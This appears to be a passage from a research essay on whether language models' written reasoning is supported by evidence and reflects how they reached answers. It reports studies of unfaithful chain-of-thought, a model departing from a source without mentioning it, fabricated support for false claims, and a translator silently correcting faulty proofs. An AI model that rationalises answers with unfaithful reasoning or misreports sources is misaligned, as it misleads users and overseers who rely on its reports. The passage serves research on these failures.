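Errors are especially hard to preserve when translating reasoning into a formal language. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Experts found that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). A common reason was that the student's faulty step wouldn't compile, so the system corrected it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), ChatGPT-6 turned a wrong proof in ordinary language into a correct one in Lean. Both cases come from mathematics, but a system that translates everyday reasoning could also correct errors,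 most easily by supplying a missing premise. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore counts a translation as faithful only if it keeps invalid steps invalid.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

Everything so far concerns context faithfulness, which is whether the evidence supports what the model wrote. Process faithfulness is whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. A trace can have either without the other. Suppose a model answers "no" to every question about pets but cites the balcony rule when asked about Nacho. The evidence supports the written reason (if it includes the "only"), but the model didn't use that reason to reach its answer. Or a model may really have predicted the barking because it expected him to go upstairs. Its trace then describes its reasoning accurately, but the evidence doesn't support that step.

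In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful traces by asking the same question in both directions. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The model said no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and no to the second 126 times. In one trace it compared hemispheres, and in the other it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, so it can't have applied the same rule to both questions.

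They asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions. They counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors were in the direction of a general bias towards yes or no. The rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These models are old, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

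Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question might change which facts a model recalls, which would explain some of the contradictions without any hidden bias. But across the models with enough cases, in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited consistent facts and changed only its argument. This resembles Nacho's case, in which the model had the facts it needed but misused them.

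Newer work hasn't produced a simple replacement for these rates. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers were less faithful to their written reasoning when the model was less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so measuring process faithfulness can't identify wrong answers. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined traces from models that had to report what a source said. In one set of tests, a Claude model argued in 65.1% of its traces that the source was misinformation before departing from it. When GPT-4o failed, it typically departed from the source without mentioning it, which gave readers no warning that the report was inaccurate.

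Most tests of process faithfulness evaluate whole responses (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026), so they can't show whether a particular step mattered. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) comes closer to testing individual steps by inserting an error into a trace and checking whether the rest of the answer follows it.

Such a test is worthwhile in Nacho's case because the model's answer begins with "Probably" and gives the reason afterwards. Language models of this kind write from left to right, so the written sentence about the stairs can't have produced that first word. The same idea may have come up in earlier reasoning that the published case doesn't include. But the model may also have added the trip to justify a guess it had already made, perhaps because dogs so often bark at delivery people.

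An experimenter could have the model write its reasons first, replace "he'll trot upstairs" with "he'll stay by the door", and let the model finish. If it still predicts the balcony routine, the step about going upstairs didn't cause the prediction. That step is unsupported either way, so the result wouldn't change the grade. But it would matter to someone trying to fix the model, because teaching it not to mention the stairs would be useless if it would make the same prediction anyway.

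### How strict should the check be?

A checker that rejects every premise the evidence doesn't state also rejects a lot of good reasoning. In one of GRACE's examples, the task is to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team has its headquarters. The model's trace includes the claim that the club IF Brommapojkarna is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm. This is true, and the final answer, Stockholm Arlanda, is right. But no passage mentions Bromma, so the annotators marked the step as a groundedness violation.

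By GRACE's definition, the annotators were correct to reject the step. Still, one passage says that a coach left the club for its "Stockholm rival", which most readers would take to mean that both clubs are in Stockholm. The annotators accepted a later step in the same trace that says the club is based in Stockholm. They rejected the earlier step because the model had added a true but unsupported detail to a conclusion it could have drawn from the text.

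Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 steps that REVEAL's annotators had marked as unsupported and found that 19 were false. Of the 21 true steps, 13 had relevant evidence but needed further reasoning or general knowledge, such as what ACM stands for. World knowledge was also the most common source of disagreement about factual steps. The sample is small, but it suggests that steps are often marked as unsupported only because confirming them takes reasoning or general knowledge beyond the evidence.

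*VeriCoT*'s results support the same conclusion. With premises from the source and from common sense, 45.2% of traces passed on a benchmark of simple rules, 25.3% on biomedical questions and 15.2% on tax law. A variant called NoPrem, which judging by its name omits these premises, passed 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Traces that passed the full version had right answers more often than the model did overall (87.0% against 80.0% on tax law, for instance), so a lax check doesn't fully explain the extra passes.

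Strictness also affects how useful the flags are. Suppose that, of 1,000 steps, 200 rely on sound common sense, 20 rely on an invented event, and the rest are directly supported. A strict checker flags 220 steps, of which 9% are inventions. A checker that accepts common sense, but misjudges 10% of the commonsense steps and 10% of the invented ones, flags 20 sound steps and 18 inventions. Nearly half of its flags are inventions, but it misses two.

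Those two might be serious. A strict check is probably right when a model is summarising a medical record, because the reader wants to know what the record contains and can supply the common sense. It is less useful for predictions, because it rejects the prediction that Nacho stays by the door as well as the one that he goes upstairs.

Besides "supported" and "unsupported", it would help to have a third label for claims that depend on a named assumption. The checker could then judge the assumption separately. It would accept "A dog downstairs isn't on the balcony" immediately and "A delivery person counts as a passer-by" as reasonable. It would flag "Nacho goes upstairs when someone comes to the gate" because nobody had reported that habit.

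The checker would also have to treat default assumptions as provisional. *VeriCoT* keeps every premise it accepts and marks any later step that contradicts one as an error. If it had accepted "Nacho stays downstairs" and the trace then cited a new memory of him running up to the balcony, the system would report a contradiction when it should drop the assumption.

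## Why models add unsupported steps, and what reduces them

Checking each step can show that Nacho's trip upstairs lacked support, but not why the model added it. Researchers have tested several explanations for similar errors. None of their experiments used the Nacho question or anything very close to it, so applying the results to this error takes some guesswork.

### Premises that help the model finish

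Models object less to an unsupported premise when it helps them reach an answer. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, showed this with arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard test. One problem gives a number of items but mentions neither their price nor Jones's birthplace. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that it couldn't work out the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the question instead stated that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

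Madiraju varied whether the premise was usable and whether it concerned someone named in the problem, with 150 items for each combination. Four open models with 2 to 26 billion parameters answered them. Software searched each response for signs that the model had flagged the question as unanswerable, and for an answer. A response could contain both. The table gives the results for premises about someone named in the problem.

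| Model | Flagged, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, unusable premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

Premises about people who weren't in the problem gave the same pattern. All 16 comparisons (four models, two kinds of person, two measures) were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The gap in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family, but it did not disappear. It may be smaller still in current models, which are far larger than any of these.

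Answering 42 isn't necessarily a mistake. As Madiraju points out, someone who says "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" may want the model to suppose that, and going along with another person's assumptions is normally cooperative. Nobody had told the models to reject premises that the problem didn't contain, so the experiment shows when models check premises on their own, not that they fail to do so when asked. However, on questions about Wikipedia passages, models sometimes wrote that the passage itself stated the invented premise, which is harder to excuse.

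The question about Nacho contained no false premise, and the model added the trip upstairs itself. But the trip is usable in the same way as the price, because it puts Nacho where the routine happens and so supports an answer of "probably". The result may explain why the model didn't check the trip after adding it, but not why it added it. The result fits Eldra's leftover bookmarks less well, since they didn't help the model answer whether she would weave more.

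A second experiment comes closer because it put the error in the reasoning rather than the question. Madiraju deleted or changed one intermediate number in a chain of reasoning and had the smallest model continue. When an early number was missing, the model still reached the right answer 41.6% of the time, compared with only 18.6% when the number was wrong. For a late number, the rates were 97.9% and 34.5%. The model flagged the wrong number in only about a third of cases, even though it could have checked the number against the problem. It would have much less information for checking a prediction about a dog's next minute.

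### What the question takes for granted

Users often build assumptions into their questions. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, ranging from a request for information to a demand for an article that supports the claim with citations. They tested six models on these queries, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning on, and again with it off or at a minimum.

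Reasoning helped a little, raising overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level. They also gave fewer neutral responses, so they sounded more definite whether they were right or wrong. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Sathyanathan and colleagues then read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed doubt while reasoning. In most of those cases it then made small errors while gathering support, and later steps built on the errors. About 12% of the failures involved outright fabrication, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that models treat agreement as what the user wants and that training to reach a single correct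 answer pushes them towards a confident conclusion.

The phrase "his upstairs balcony barking routine" in the Nacho question presupposes only that he has such a routine, which is true. It doesn't presuppose that he is about to perform it. The question is therefore close to neutral on the five-level scale, and the 26–42% figure doesn't apply to it.

The wording could still encourage a "yes" because it describes the performance in advance, so the model only has to get the dog to the right place. Garg and colleagues' method of producing questions may add to this. They instruct the generator to choose situations in which a reasonable person who didn't know the rule could answer either way, because otherwise common sense would be enough to answer the question. A stranger at the gate fits this requirement well, since most people would expect a loud terrier to bark. An experimenter could measure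 the wording's effect by also asking "What will Nacho do?", which doesn't mention the routine, and "How soon will he start his balcony routine?", which assumes the performance will happen. If the trip upstairs appears far more often in answers to the second question, the presupposition is probably part of the cause.

### Errors about facts the model knows

A model can get a fact wrong while reasoning but right when asked about it directly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, call this a context-sensitive factual hallucination. To count such errors, they gave 2,500 problems to two Qwen models with 4 billion parameters. A much larger model graded the answers, found the faulty step in each wrong one, and classified the step as either conflicting with the context or misstating a fact. It rewrote each misstated fact as a separate question, which the researchers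 gave to the small model with no other text. A correct answer meant that the small model had known the fact.

One of the two models got 33.7% of the problems wrong. In 68% of those errors (22.8% of all its answers), it went wrong because of a fact it knew. With a different model as the judge, the share of errors was 59%.

The method probably overstates the influence of context, because a single retry of a known failure can succeed by chance. Asking the separate question many times, and rerunning the original problem just as often, would distinguish the effect of context from chance.

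This test doesn't fully apply to Nacho's case, because the model has no way to determine whether he will go upstairs. The closest equivalent is to ask the question proposed earlier in a fresh session: in how many of 100 such deliveries would he go upstairs? If the answer is 20 but the model's full answers regularly have him go upstairs, something about the task is distorting the model's own estimate.

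A model may distort the facts it retrieves because of what it learned in training. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) examines the internal activity of models that are given the right facts, in graphs or tables, and still answer wrongly. The models' attention concentrated on shortcut-like cues in the structure, and the layers that should have tied the answer to the supplied facts failed to do so, so the models relied on what they had memorised.

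Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, suggest how such habits might form. They treat text prediction as a search through a graph whose nodes are things and whose edges are transitions the model has learned. Early in training, memorised paths can override the context. Later, a multi-step path that the model has followed many times can collapse into a shortcut. A model that has read about many dogs barking at delivery people might go straight from "delivery person" to "barking", and then add the stairs because this dog barks on a balcony. That would fit an answer that gives its verdict before its reason, but so would other explanations. Testing this one would require looking inside gpt-5-mini, which outsiders can't do.

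### Guesses late in the reasoning

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 into 17 types. Experts labelled about 10,000 of the steps and a language model labelled the rest. One type, hypothesis generation, is an educated guess from limited evidence. On average, these guesses came later in traces that didn't reach the right answer (0.47, where 0 is the start of a trace and 1 is the end) than in traces that did (0.35). In one failed trace, the model uses a formula meant for a different kind of Sudoku grid, accepts it "for now", and eventually gives a wrong answer, "given the time I've spent".

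Late guesses could cause wrong answers, but Chen and colleagues note that a model may equally start to speculate because its earlier attempts have failed. They don't regard hypotheses as harmful in themselves.

Problem difficulty could also produce the whole pattern. Suppose there are 100 traces on easy problems and 100 on hard ones, and models get 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones right whether or not they guess late. They guess late in 10 of the easy traces and 60 of the hard ones. Of the 70 traces with late guesses, 9 + 18 = 27 are right, or 39%. Of the other 130, 81 + 12 = 93 are right, or 72%. Late guesses do no harm in this example, but the traces that contain them are right less often because most of those traces are on hard problems.

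*Thinking to Recall* (2026) rules out question difficulty as an explanation by comparing traces for the same question. The researchers collected 100 answers to each question, used a model with web search to check the facts in every trace, and compared the traces that contained a false fact with those that didn't. They conclude that false facts in the reasoning encourage false final answers. However, something else might have caused both the false fact and the wrong answer in a trace. Madiraju's altered numbers are stronger evidence of causation because the experimenter introduced the error, though the result comes from one small model.

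A bad step can certainly do damage, but it is less clear whether speculation itself does. The difference in timing was weaker in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, and the published answer about Nacho is too short to divide into early and late parts.

### Rewarding sound steps

Training may encourage unsupported steps. If it rewards only the final answer, an invented step that happens to lead to the right answer is rewarded as much as a sound one, and the model gains nothing by admitting that the evidence is insufficient. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning alone, or training on worked examples alone, tends to add hallucinations, while a full training sequence that combines the two can reduce them.

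The obvious remedy is to reward the steps as well, which made models both more faithful and more accurate in Pham and colleagues' experiment with GRACE. That approach needs a checker trained on labelled steps. Hu and colleagues do without one by using the model's agreement with itself. During training, the model writes eight answers to each problem. It then compares every step of an answer with each of the other seven answers, scoring +1 if the other answer supports the step, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The step's consistency is a weighted sum:

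consistency = Σ (weight × score)

The weight is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.2 for an incorrect one. More consistent steps receive slightly more credit when the answer is correct and slightly less blame when it is incorrect.

This method beat the next-best training method by 1.80, 1.01 and 1.50 points on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, averaged over seven tests of maths and factual accuracy. It took about 40% longer than ordinary training. In one of the models, errors about known facts fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all answers. But the 22.8% was measured before any of this training, and ordinary reinforcement learning also raised the model's scores, so the consistency scores probably don't explain the whole drop. Steps that conflicted with the context, which seem more closely related to Nacho's case, went up from 7.1% to 7.7%.

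Agreement between answers is least useful for catching the errors a model makes most reliably. Suppose one of the eight answers wrongly has Nacho going upstairs. If five of the other seven contain the same mistake and two correctly keep him by the door, the step scores 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, and the training treats it as inconsistent. If six contain the mistake and only one keeps him by the door, the step scores 6 × 0.2 − 0.8 = +0.4, and the training treats it as consistent.

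### Linking memories to their source

A memory system can also link each stored memory to the record it came from, so that the model can check the memory against the record. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, built such a system, WikiTrace, for agents that learn from earlier tasks. It links each short lesson it stores to the full log of an earlier attempt and to a summary of why that attempt succeeded or failed. The researchers prompt the agent to open these records when a lesson lacks a detail the agent needs, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and also whenever an action fails.

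Memory sometimes makes agents worse. An LLM judge examined 355 failures, across several memory systems, on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. It traced 52% of them to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. One such lesson was that a household task was over once an object sat beside a lit lamp, but the log of the original attempt showed that the task was not over at that point.

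Across eight sets of tasks, the agent scored 79.5 on average without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their links. Adding the links also reduced regression, which is how often the agent fails a task that it usually solves without memory, from 6.5% to 4.5%. Running the agent again without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so agents fail many such tasks by chance. The extra reading made each task cost about 1.17 times as much.

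The judge's counts show which failures became rarer.

| Cause of the failure | Lessons alone | Lessons with links |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 15 | 7 |
| The lesson was valid but didn't apply to the task | 11 | 6 |
| The agent misused a valid lesson | 2 | 6 |
| The agent followed one lesson and missed a better one | 10 | 9 |
| No connection to any lesson | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 62 | 46 |

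Failures from wrong or inapplicable lessons fell from 26 to 13. Misuse of a valid lesson, the closest match to a reasoning failure, rose from 2 to 6. Numbers this small could easily be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that links help with misuse.

Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source records. But the agent with links to those records also had a prompt with instructions on when to doubt its lessons, and the other agent had neither. For three of the five benchmarks, the researchers separated out the runs in which the agent with links never opened a source record. In those runs, it still beat the agent with lessons alone by 0.6 to 12.4 points and reported relying on fewer lessons. The prompt may account for part of the improvement by making the agent more selective about which lessons it used.

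For an assistant that remembers facts about people and pets, a link to the source could help when a summary has dropped an "only". The answering model could follow "usually begins" back to the essay and find the original rule, if the essay contained it. But the model would need a reason to look, and WikiTrace's conditions for opening the source would probably not have applied, because Nacho's two memories agree with each other and seem complete. Even after reading the full rule, a model could still have him climb the stairs to satisfy it.

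### Asking the model to show what it used

Garg and colleagues instruct the answering model to "EXPLICITLY RESTATE which memories you used", but this didn't prevent the published failures. According to their diagnosis, the model quoted the right memory about Marek's coin and then hedged, and in the Nacho answer it presented an invented habit as a memory. The instruction may still make such errors rarer. Testing this would require running the benchmark again without it.

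Restating memories shows which ones the model retrieved, but the error is in what the model added. A more direct instruction would ask the model to list everything its answer assumes that is in neither the memories nor the question. For the published answer, the list would include "Nacho goes upstairs", and for the expected answer, it would include "Nacho stays downstairs". A reader could then compare the two assumptions. None of these studies tested such an instruction, so its effect is unknown.

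Some cautionary prompts make models less accurate. Madiraju had the smallest model label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This result comes from one prompt on one model of about 2 billion parameters, and a stronger model might handle the prompt without trouble.

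Prompting a model to work out what went wrong looks more promising. DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, often checked their answers unprompted, but DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers, all of them formatting errors, and QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Chen and colleagues took 62 cases in which a model had failed to correct itself, cut off the reasoning after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The model then got 43 of the 62 right.

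Some of those 43 answers might have been corrected on any second attempt. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of a different system, answering again step by step corrected 31% of failures. The researchers also knew that all 62 answers were wrong. An assistant's user usually doesn't know whether an answer is wrong, and the same prompt might lead a model to change correct answers.

A second model can check the reasoning so that the first doesn't have to check its own. Madiraju gave models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. The largest model marked 29.3% of solutions containing an invented fact as invalid, against 4.7% of those missing a necessary step and 2.0% of intact ones. Madiraju had expected the models to accept invented facts more often than gaps. The result suggests that a judge may detect an addition like the trip upstairs more readily than the model producing the answer,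 though the largest judge still missed most of the invented facts and the smaller ones did worse.

### What caution costs

A model that never adds an event will make fewer bad predictions, but also fewer good ones. In *MemFail*, someone finds a toy soldier belonging to Gideon, the teacup painter, and the expected answer is "yes". That answer assumes Gideon becomes wistful, though nobody has reported this and he may not even have seen the soldier yet. The prediction is still reasonable because the essay describes him becoming nostalgic when such keepsakes turn up. Nacho's memories contain no similar link between a visitor and the stairs. A rule against all added events would treat the two cases alike and get Gideon's wrong.

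How cautious to be depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c, and declining to answer is worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, it is worth giving only when:

p − c(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, an answer needs to be more than 50% likely to be correct. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the answer needs to be at least 90% likely. A wrong forecast about a terrier hurts nobody. But for the user with the peanut allergy, a mistake could do so much harm that no guess that she has outgrown it would justify choosing the satay. The model should ask her or choose another dish.

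Often the model can state the assumption its answer depends on instead of guessing or refusing to answer. In the earlier illustration, Nacho performs on 18 of 100 deliveries, so "no" would be right 82 times. "I can't tell" would never be wrong, but it would leave out useful information. "Not unless he goes upstairs" would be true all 100 times, as long as he performs only on the balcony. The person asking, who can presumably see the dog, would also learn what to watch for.

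Stating an assumption doesn't make it likely, though. "Probably, assuming he trots upstairs" states the added step, but a reader will still expect a performance. A model also shouldn't list every assumption it makes, because some are obvious, such as that a dog by the front door isn't on the balcony. It should state the assumptions that could be false and would change the answer if they were, and base its main answer on the more likely alternative.

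Some applications, such as summarising medical records, shouldn't allow even a labelled guess. When answers must come only from the source, Madiraju recommends that evaluators state this requirement in the prompt and score directly whether the model follows it, instead of inferring this from how often the model refuses to answer when a fact is missing.
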